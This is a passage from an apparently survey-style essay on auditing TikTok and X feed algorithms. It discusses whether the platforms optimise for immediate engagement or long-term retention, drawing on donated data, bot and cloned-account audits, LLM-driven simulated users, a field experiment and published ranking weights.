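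Donated files could help test whether completion is too hard to predict. A researcher could train a model on each donor's first few months to predict which later videos the donor would finish. Suppose donors finished 70% of the videos that the model rated in the top half and 20% of those in the bottom half, an average of 45%. TikTok has far more data, so it could probably have avoided showing many of the skipped videos if better ones were available. The researcher still wouldn't know whether TikTok showed them to explore, to gain a few seconds or to bring people back. Asking users what they thought of the videos would help. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) did something similar by combining 100 donated files with study sessions that recorded people's preferences.

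The files also show when people return to the app. Yang and colleagues found that visits averaged about eight minutes in every addiction-risk group, but donors at moderate or high risk came back every four to five hours on average, and those at low risk every nine hours. A researcher could check whether people return sooner after visits with more skipped videos. A correlation wouldn't prove that the skipped videos brought them back, because someone in a restless mood might both skip more and open the app more often. Only an experiment that varied the videos at random could rule out that explanation, and TikTok is in the best position to run one.

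### The leaked formula

TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote the internal document, "TikTok Algo 101", to explain the feed to employees without technical training. An employee gave it to the New York Times, which reported on it in December 2021. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic, according to Gizmodo. The document describes adding daily active users as the "ultimate goal" and names retention and time spent as the measures to optimize. The Times reported that the document also lists "long-term user value" as a goal. A flowchart described in *What Makes TikTok Tick* links daily use to time spent and retention, and those to likes, comments and video quality.

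The document also gives a formula for scoring each video for a particular user:

$$P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}}+P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}}+E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}}+P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

The Times didn't define the terms, but each P appears to be the predicted probability that the user will like, comment on or play the video, and E appears to be the expected playing time. Each V seems to be the value that TikTok attaches to that response. The feed shows the videos with the highest scores. The document calls this equation a "highly simplified" version of the real one.

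Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, a second of playing time 1 and a play 2. Video X has a 5% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a comment, an expected playing time of 20 seconds and a 90% chance of being played. It scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 20 + 1.8 = 22.4. Video Y has a 15% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment, an expected playing time of 15 seconds and an 80% chance of being played. It scores 1.5 + 0.4 + 15 + 1.6 = 18.5, so TikTok would show X. If TikTok raised the value of a like to 60 points, X would score 24.9 and Y would score 26, so TikTok would show Y instead.

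TikTok might raise that value because a month-long test found that people who like more videos come back more often, because likes encourage creators to post, or because a manager prefers likes. The formula is the same in each case, so an auditor who recovered every P and V exactly would still not know whether TikTok had chosen the values for their effects today or next year. The real equation could also contain terms for effects further in the future.

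The formula rewards likes and playing time but has no separate term for finishing a video, which appears to support Zannettou and colleagues' inference. However, the real equation could include such a term. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that TikTok's documentation describes watching to the end as a strong signal.

The agreement on time and likes is also weak evidence that the method works. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, most large platforms rank posts by a weighted combination of predicted responses, because they can't easily measure how one recommendation affects their long-term goals. Someone who knew this could have guessed, without any donated data, that TikTok rewards time and likes. The inference also wasn't blind, because Zannettou and colleagues began recruiting the month after the Times article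 appeared, and they cite it. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* points out that an anonymous Chinese guide with the same formula, apparently about TikTok's sister app Douyin, had been circulating since January 2021.

The leaked document lists return visits as a target. The donated data could not show whether the feed optimized for retention, because the study excluded people who had left TikTok and skipped days when donors didn't use it. The same histories could have come from a feed with γ = 0 whose users grew fonder of it.

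One proposal in the document does involve some foresight. The proposal is to prevent boredom by lowering the score of videos in a category the user has already watched that day. Researchers could look for this in donated histories by checking whether the feed spaces out cooking videos, for example, more than would happen by chance. But a myopic model would also space them out if it had learned that people tend to skip the fifth cooking video of the day.

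## TikTok: election-year bots and repeats of earlier bot audits

Donated histories record what TikTok showed real people, but researchers need bots to rerun a history with one habit changed. TikTok suits such tests because its For You feed, the main page of recommendations, plays one video after another and gives users few choices. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used bots to compare what TikTok recommended to Republican and Democratic accounts before the presidential election. Several of them had worked on the earlier audit that found a left-leaning skew on YouTube.

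### The 2024 election audit

Every week from the end of April to early November, the researchers opened 21 new accounts on 21 phones, which appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine of the accounts were Democratic, nine were Republican and three were neutral. On the first day, each partisan account spent a minute on each of up to 400 recent videos from eight channels on its side. Over the next six days, it watched ten videos an hour from the For You feed, for up to ten seconds each.

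The team attempted 567 of these runs and kept 323. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's story of the project, describes Texas phones that went offline in the summer when nobody was available to fix them. The team had planned to keep only accounts that watched at least 500 recommended videos, but lowered the minimum to 150. The remaining accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos. Three language models labelled the politics of the 26% that had English transcripts.

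The researchers scored each feed as the share of its political videos that supported Republicans or attacked Democrats, minus the share that did the reverse. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Both figures appear to be percentage points. For example, a Republican account whose political videos were 50% matching and 8% opposing would score +0.42, while a Democratic account with 38.5% matching and 15.5% opposing would score −0.23. The Republican score is 0.19 further from zero, which is close to the overall skew of about 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report.

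Most of the opposing videos were attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts received. Videos praising the other side were rare, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts.

### What visible engagement would predict

Popularity alone might explain why TikTok showed more Republican videos, but that depends on how popularity is measured. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analyzed 51,680 political videos and found that Republican-leaning videos reached more viewers, while Democratic-leaning ones drew more comments and shares. A feed that promotes popular videos could therefore lean Republican or Democratic, depending on whether it ranks them by views or comments.

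Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models to predict what such feeds would show (their methods section counts 39). Each model uses one measure of engagement, such as a video's likes or its channel's followers, or a combination of several. Some versions also favour recent videos. For each week, the researchers took the videos that the bots had seen up to then and rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1. They then drew as many videos as a bot had watched, giving each video a chance of selection proportional to its engagement, and calculated the political score of the draw. They repeated this 100 times. On average, the score comes out at roughly

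$$\frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the engagement of video $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 for a video on the Republican side and −1 for one on the Democratic side. With 100 videos on each side, and 20% more likes on the average Democratic one, a feed that followed likes would score (100 − 120) / 220, or about −0.09.

A video collects more views and likes when TikTok recommends it more often, so some of the models use likes or comments per recommendation. These models estimate the number of recommendations as plays minus shares.

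The observed skew of about 0.2 was well above what any of these models predicted, and many of them predicted a Democratic lean. This is good evidence that TikTok wasn't just showing these accounts whatever had the most visible engagement.

It is much weaker evidence against engagement as TikTok's objective. The models use public totals, which are the same for every viewer, whereas the formula in TikTok's leaked document uses predictions for each user. People who follow Democratic politics might watch an attack on their side for nine seconds and a speech by their candidate for seven. A myopic feed that maximised watch time would then show them the attack. Public like counts wouldn't reveal this, and TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video.

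The researchers tried to estimate how large such a hidden difference would have to be. The largest Republican advantage they could measure was in a combined engagement score, and it would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew. But 9.4 times a small advantage may still be modest, and watch time could differ between the parties' videos far more than likes do. They also checked whether Democrats comment on Republican videos more than Republicans comment on Democratic ones, which might have led TikTok to recommend more Republican videos to Democrats than the reverse. In a sample of comments, Republicans commented across party lines more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

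The training videos could also have contributed to the skew. The team matched channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, the two sets of bots may have differed in more than party. For these reasons, Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. Their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), described the same data as showing "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". The published version uses the word "skew" instead, which fits the evidence better.

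### One week per account

The audit covers 27 weeks, but each account ran for a week at most. Both groups' feeds became more partisan as the election approached. Because every account was new, this trend reflects changes in TikTok, its videos or its users over those months, not how a feed changes as one person keeps using it. If TikTok showed new users one mix of videos and switched to another after a month, the audit would have recorded only the first mix.

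The bots' schedule was also a poor test of retention. An account could watch up to 1,200 recommended videos in batches of ten, or 120 visits in six days. Selecting videos to bring people back would have made little difference for a user who returned almost every hour whatever the feed showed.

Political videos became much more common right after the training day, then less common over the following days, but they stayed more common than on the neutral accounts. This suggests that the recommender has a long memory, which, as on YouTube, is not evidence of planning.

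### Repeating earlier audits

Platforms change, so an audit's findings may not last. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, a team at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia tried to repeat earlier bot studies, mainly a 2022 one by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman and the bot experiments by Vombatkere and colleagues. The work took about nine person-months over five months. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. TikTok changed its web pages several times during the project, which broke the bots. About a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements.

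The team ran its bots on TikTok's website in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the 2022 study's data were collected. Each test used two bots with the same settings, but one did something extra, such as watching certain videos for longer, liking them or following their creators. The researchers then measured how far the two feeds diverged.

The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching a video had a weaker effect, similar to liking it. In the repeat, watching had the strongest effect and following came second. Liking personalised the feed only when the bot kept to certain topics. The earlier studies also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. In the repeat, playing a video twice had only a slightly stronger effect than playing it once, but playing it four times had a strong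 effect.

These rankings are based on small differences. When one bot watched random videos for longer, the similarity between the two feeds' hashtags fell by only about 2 percentage points over the test. Most tests used a single pair of bots and ran once.

The results also depend on the measure. Besides hashtags, the team looked at popularity, on the theory that a feed shifts from popular videos towards niche ones as it becomes personalised. If so, the average number of plays per video should fall further for the bot that took the extra action.

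| Extra action | Change in average plays, ordinary bot | Change in average plays, bot with the extra action |
|---|---|---|
| Liking or following at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liking by topic or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Watching random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watching chosen topics for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows changed the feed greatly, while watching random videos for longer had the opposite of the expected effect. An auditor with only play counts would have ranked the actions almost in reverse. The chosen topics may have made little difference because they were broad and popular, such as food, pets and comedy.

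The measured effect of location also depended on how the team compared hashtags. The strict measure was the share of hashtags two videos had in common, so two shared hashtags out of ten made 20%. The lenient measure counted any match as 100%. On the strict measure, the feeds of bots in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as those of bots that were all in the United States. On the lenient measure, similarity was around 65% for bots in different countries and 80–90% for bots in the United States.

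### Actions that may never have counted

After the tests, the team requested the bots' data from TikTok under European data protection law. The viewing histories matched the bots' logs almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that the team used only through the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared. A few months earlier, Karnam and colleagues had found all of their bot's likes in its data file, so the problem doesn't affect every audit.

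A missing record doesn't prove that the recommender ignored the action. But if likes and follows never reached the recommender and only watching did, the new ranking reflects how TikTok's website works and not a change in its algorithm. The large fall in popularity for bots that liked and followed at random would then have to be chance variation between two accounts. If chance can produce differences of almost 50 percentage points, a single pair of bots is far too small a sample.

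Yan and Wu (2026) also had trouble training bots through passive watching. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, they report that TikTok hardly responded when bots watched partisan videos to acquire political leanings. They then had the bots search for well-known partisan channels and watch 50 videos a day there for three days. Before the main experiment, they checked each bot's feed for the intended leaning, and 17 of 20 bots passed. Without that check, they could have mistaken a failure to train the bots for a lack of personalisation.

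### Cloned accounts

Two bots with the same settings soon receive different videos, so their histories diverge before the auditor has tested anything. The counterfactual bots on YouTube avoided this by watching the same sequence of videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method for TikTok's mobile app. The researchers recorded the viewing signals that one account sent to TikTok and submitted the same signals for new accounts, which gave those accounts the same history without playing the videos.

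To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then retrieved the next 200 recommendations for each account without registering a watch or a skip, so the measurement didn't affect the feed. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and all five received far more than three fresh accounts did.

The researchers used cloned accounts to study how well people can remove a topic from their feed. An account first watched videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting until the topic made up around 40% of its feed. Some of its clones then skipped such videos, while others marked them "Not Interested". In an initial test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that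 of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In the main experiment, which had five runs per topic, the button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

After 200 videos, some clones started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the first group then received significantly more videos on the topic than the second.

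| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The clones had started watching the videos again, and a myopic feed that responds to recent viewing would show them more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that TikTok tempts people back to old habits, though the word "relapse" may suggest it.

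Cloning would be more useful for the paired-account test of planning, because both accounts in a pair could start with exactly the same history. Their return habits would still be correlated with differences in taste, though. The method also copies only videos watched in the feed, not searches, and Kaplan and colleagues tested it on histories of about 200 videos. It is not known whether TikTok would treat a year of viewing that arrives all at once like a year of real use.

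### AI agents as users

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to control their bots, whereas most bots follow simple rules, such as watching every video for ten seconds. They ran 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, location, education and political outlook based on census and survey data. GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

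Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty gave X the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 gave a different age, gender or location. GPT-4o received the same instructions in all four groups, so any difference between their feeds beyond chance would come from the details X could see.

On average, age, gender and location made little difference. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 252 results for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to these details differently for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out on average. Joint tests support this, but the researchers treat the results for individual personas as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

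The study also used the accounts to compare X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. The increase in right-leaning posts was about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning personas, so matching posts to users' politics does not fully explain it. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, so these differences reflect the wider pool of posts as well as the ranking.

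GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do, and its instructions discouraged it from ignoring five posts in a row. A bigger problem for studying retention is that the agents chose what to like, but the researchers chose when they came back, with eight sessions a day at random times. An auditor could let an agent decide whether to open the app, but the result would show what brings GPT-4o back, and nobody knows how closely that resembles what brings people back.

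### Four reasons why a repeat can fail

When a repeated audit gets a different result, TikTok may have changed its algorithm or detected the bots, the videos on the platform may have changed, or the auditors may have made different choices. The Slovak team couldn't fully separate these causes, partly because the earlier studies hadn't released the videos their bots encountered. Future auditors could separate them better if they planned for it.

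Suppose an old audit found that following cooking channels raised the share of cooking videos by 20 percentage points, and a repeat with a redesigned bot finds only 5. The auditor can measure the redesign's effect by running the old and new bots at the same time. If the old bot now finds 12 points, the redesign accounts for 7 of the missing 15. The auditor can also apply the new measure to stored feeds from the old audit. The Slovak team found that bots in one older design watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of other videos. This mistake could have distorted the results without any change at TikTok.

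Detection is harder to rule out, because TikTok doesn't always tell an account that it has been flagged. TikTok banned five of the Slovak team's bots towards the end of the study and another 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up. Some of the bots' internet connections were in the wrong country, which may have given them away. In the cooking example, the auditor could ask people to repeat the old routine by hand on their phones. If they find an effect of 16 points where the old bot found 12, TikTok's treatment of bots probably explains 4 more of the missing points. This assumes that TikTok wasn't already treating the original study's bots differently from people.

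The last 4 points would come from new content or a new algorithm. Content changes constantly, and nobody can rerun the 2024 campaign. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 bots during the same election, but to study how TikTok responds to an interest in news and politics. An audit of a lasting topic like cooking is easier to repeat. Accounts with no history can show whether cooking videos have become rarer for everyone, which would point to a change in supply, although a new algorithm could also be the cause.

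Auditors therefore have to infer a changed algorithm mostly by ruling out the other three causes. Bots that run continuously with the same design would provide better evidence. If their feeds changed within a few days across many unrelated topics, a new version of the algorithm would be a more likely reason than new videos. Continuous runs matter especially for tests of long horizons, which take months, because TikTok may change its algorithm several times during the test. Running both accounts of a pair over the same period keeps the comparison fair, but the result may be an average over several versions of the algorithm.

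## X: browser-extension panels and a field experiment

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" feed, which was the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts they didn't follow. Because users controlled the setting, researchers could run a field experiment without the company's help by paying people to switch feeds.

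*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment from the summer of 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and then surveyed them again. In all, 4,965 people finished, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

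### Switching the algorithm on and off

The study has two experiments. In the first, some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the second, some of the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The rest of each group kept the feed they had. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

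| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on the first four outcomes, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. For example, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The second experiment had three times as many people as the first and would easily have detected a change of 0.12 in the other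 direction, so too little data can't explain why switching off didn't reverse the effects.

The engagement result is closer to a measure of retention than anything measured in the audits of YouTube and TikTok. Some 82% of those who switched the algorithm on said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't. These figures are self-reported, and they compare a whole ranking algorithm with none. Groups of about 600 people are barely large enough to detect a difference of five percentage points, and far too small to detect a change in retention as small as Kuaishou's.

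### Why the effect might persist

To find out what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

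The researchers also collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Because of their new follows, the chronological feeds of people who switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

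Gauthier and colleagues conclude that this helps explain the asymmetry. The algorithm introduces people to activists, and those who follow the activists keep seeing their posts after switching the algorithm off. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 18 bots that only followed accounts and read both feeds during the 2022 US midterm elections. The politics of the accounts a bot followed was the strongest predictor of its feed's slant, and the algorithm added a small shift to the right for all groups of bots.

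But nobody in the field experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that people keep following the accounts they followed under the algorithm after it is switched off comes from users who had chosen the algorithmic feed, or never changed the default, before the study began. They may differ from people who choose a chronological feed, for instance in how much control they want over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge, however, that they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. An experiment could settle this by having some chronological users switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and off for the next seven.

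### A lasting effect without a lasting aim

A myopic ranker can change whom people follow for years, which may make it look as if it had planned to do so. Suppose a ranker with γ = 0 gets one point for each like. A user has a 12% chance of liking an activist's post and a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, so the ranker shows the activist's post. Suppose also that, on average, one in 50 such posts leads the user to follow the activist who wrote it. If that activist posts five times a day, the follow adds 1,825 posts to the user's chronological feed over the next year. The ranker chose the 50 posts only for their likes, an expected six in total, and gave no weight to anything that came after them.

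A ranker that planned ahead would count those later posts, because a user who follows more accounts may find more to like tomorrow. It might therefore show the activist even if the immediate chance of a like were only 8%. The simulated recommender that polarized its users made sacrifices of this kind, but Gauthier and colleagues' data show no obvious sign of them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was mostly choosing posts that were already popular. But an average can hide some sacrifices, and a post's total likes don't measure how likely a particular user is to like it.

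An auditor could try to distinguish a myopic ranker from one that plans ahead by comparing posts that get the same immediate response but lead to different numbers of follows. A myopic ranker that counts only likes would rank these posts equally, while a planner would rank the ones that lead to more follows higher. This comparison fails if the company rewards the ranker directly for follows, as X now appears to do.

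### What people value and what the feed promotes

Browser extensions can also record posts that a feed algorithm leaves out. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Their extension saved each person's For You feed along with the posts available from the accounts they followed. A language model then scored the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers compared the available posts with those that reached the For You feed to estimate how much X promoted or demoted each value.

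They then compared the order in which X promoted the values with the order in which each person ranked them in a survey. Their measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With only four values, suppose someone ranks them as caring, nature, security and tradition. If the feed promotes nature most, then security, then tradition and finally caring, the correlation is

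$$1-\frac{6\,(3^2+1^2+1^2+1^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)}=-0.2$$

The numbers in the first brackets are how many places each value moved.

The posts available from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that X promoted correlated negatively with people's own values, at −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. X promoted values such as tradition, security and following rules, and demoted caring and dependability. In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the evidence is stronger for a partisan gap than for a mismatch among all users.

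Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't (a correlation of −0.070). Someone who replies to argue with a post may train the algorithm to show them more posts like it, which they then also argue with.

This loop can arise in a system that optimizes only for immediate responses. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, the chances are 2% and 1%. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, the agreeable post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the infuriating one scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. With these probabilities, the infuriating post scores higher whenever a reply is worth more than ten likes.

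The loop is a hypothesis. Epstein and colleagues say their findings are consistent with it, but that future work must test it causally and with more data. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, which would be about 65 of 961 actions by 149 people. A direct test would vary how often people see posts they want to argue with, then measure whether X shows them more. Researchers have the means to do this. In another independent study, described by Gauthier and colleagues, Piccardi and others used an extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those people felt about the other party.

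Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual tweets, which measures what someone wants from a feed more directly than abstract values do. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm promoted emotional tweets that attacked the user's political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers ranked tweets by what people said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more tweets from their own political side.

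This gap suggests a short horizon only if the posts people dislike drive them away, since a company looking months ahead would then avoid showing them. If people who argue with strangers come back every evening to see the answers, a feed that aims at retention would also promote arguments. An extension that reorders feeds could test whether such posts bring people back by randomly varying how many of them people see and recording when they next open X.

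### What the published code reveals

X has published parts of its ranking code several times, so outsiders can check some of these inferences. The 2023 release included a formula much like TikTok's. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the company changed the file containing these weights soon after releasing it. This is probably why Epstein and colleagues, who cite the same file, put a reply at up to 27 likes. They collected their data more than a year later, and X may have changed the weight again by then.

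X published a new system in January 2026, built around a version of its Grok AI model, but VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reports that X left out the weights. In May, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run. A much larger release on 13 August added the working weights and the systems that filter posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the published code had grown to 10 to 15 times its earlier size. According to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it at that point.

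X has kept changing the weights since then. Peter Mick, a user who reviews each release with the help of an AI model, lists the weights as of around the start of December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The ranker multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of the response it applies to.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
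| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply between people who follow each other is therefore worth about 28 likes, so X still rewards at least some replies heavily. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies to such posts don't count. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force but can't confirm it, because X hasn't published the switch that turns it on. Even if the rule is in force, the loop that Epstein and colleagues propose could continue, since a post can infuriate people without asking them to respond.

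Every response in this list happens when the user sees the post or soon after, and none is a return to the app the next day. On this evidence, the formula looks myopic, but, as with TikTok's, we can't tell from the weights how far ahead the company looked when it set them.

The changing penalty for "Not interested" partly shows how X tunes its weights. Mick records it as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, before the latest value of −55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is almost exactly 5%. Such round steps suggest that engineers, or an automatic search, are adjusting the weight and monitoring the results, but the code doesn't show which results they monitor or for how long.

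X has also left out much of what an outsider would need to reproduce a feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists two omissions: the trained values of Phoenix, the model that predicts responses, and the way X builds a record of each user's past actions. Auditors can therefore see how many points a like earns but not the probability the live model assigns to a like. They also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this. Duskin and colleagues argue that even complete code would not be enough to predict the algorithm's effects, since recommendations also depend on a vast and largely hidden network of follows.

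The dated releases could still help auditors recognise a change in the algorithm, which was hard in the repeated TikTok audits. If X announces that a weight has risen by 10%, researchers with a panel already running can check whether feeds change that week in the predicted direction. A clear match would be evidence that the published weights are real and that the panel can detect changes of that size.

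### Testing audits where the answer is known

Auditors can rarely check their conclusions against the truth, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, built a simulated version of Twitter where they could. They trained models to predict likes and retweets, using 16.7 million tweet views that volunteers had donated through a browser extension. They then simulated 15 days of feeds for 6,363 real French accounts. One feed took tweets from the accounts each user followed and ranked them by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet. The other showed the newest tweets first. The ranked feed's objective was therefore known exactly, and it was myopic.

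The researchers then simulated what an auditor with bots would have found. Studies of Twitter often find that its algorithm shows older tweets than a chronological feed does. In the simulation, the size of this difference depended heavily on how the auditor set up the bots.

| Set-up | Median age of tweets, chronological | Median age of tweets, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
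| Follows as many accounts as real users do | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reads 10 tweets per session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reads 50 tweets per session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Bots that follow few accounts make Twitter's chronological and ranked feeds look more alike than they are for real users. The chronological feed soon runs out of new tweets and shows older ones, while the ranked feed selects from fewer tweets. One sentence in the paper suggests that such bots overestimate the difference, but the paper's figures and discussion indicate that they underestimate it. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, whereas the bots in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

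Short sessions, by contrast, exaggerate the difference between the feeds. If 200 tweets are available, the first ten in each feed may have nothing in common, but anyone who scrolls through all 200 will see the same tweets in both. With realistic sessions, the variety of authors was about 30% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, but an auditor who collected only the top ten tweets would have put the figure at 40%. The volunteers read a median of 30 tweets per session. Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts in each feed, so people who read only the top of their feeds may have experienced a bigger contrast than the averages suggest.

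The simulation also shows how an auditor can mistake an objective's effect for the objective itself. The ranking system counted only likes and retweets, but across all users, its feed showed tweets from far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. An auditor might have concluded that the system favoured the far right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, they found that the ranking mostly showed people more of their own side. Far-left users, for instance, saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the main centrist party.

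That explanation doesn't fully account for Gauthier and colleagues' results, because X's algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%. In the simulation, though, the ranked feed also showed far-left users up to twice as many tweets from certain far-right politicians, apparently because both groups were hostile to elites. A ranker that only predicts engagement can therefore show people more content from the other side, and an auditor who measures politics on a single left–right scale won't see why.

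Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's platform can't yet test methods for detecting a long horizon, because each session is independent of the last and what the feed shows doesn't change the user. Researchers could let sessions affect later ones and let the feed change the user, then build two rankers with the same reward, one with γ = 0 and one with γ = 0.99. They could run the paired-account test on both and count how often it distinguishes them. If habitual and occasional users in the simulation also had different tastes, the same runs would measure how often the test wrongly classifies a myopic feed as long-horizon.

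## Chatbots and companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let users talk with an AI character that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional hero. Because a chatbot writes its replies instead of picking from existing posts as a feed does, an auditor has to look for signs of a retention target in the wording. The most obvious place to look is the reply to a user who says goodbye.

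### Replies to a goodbye

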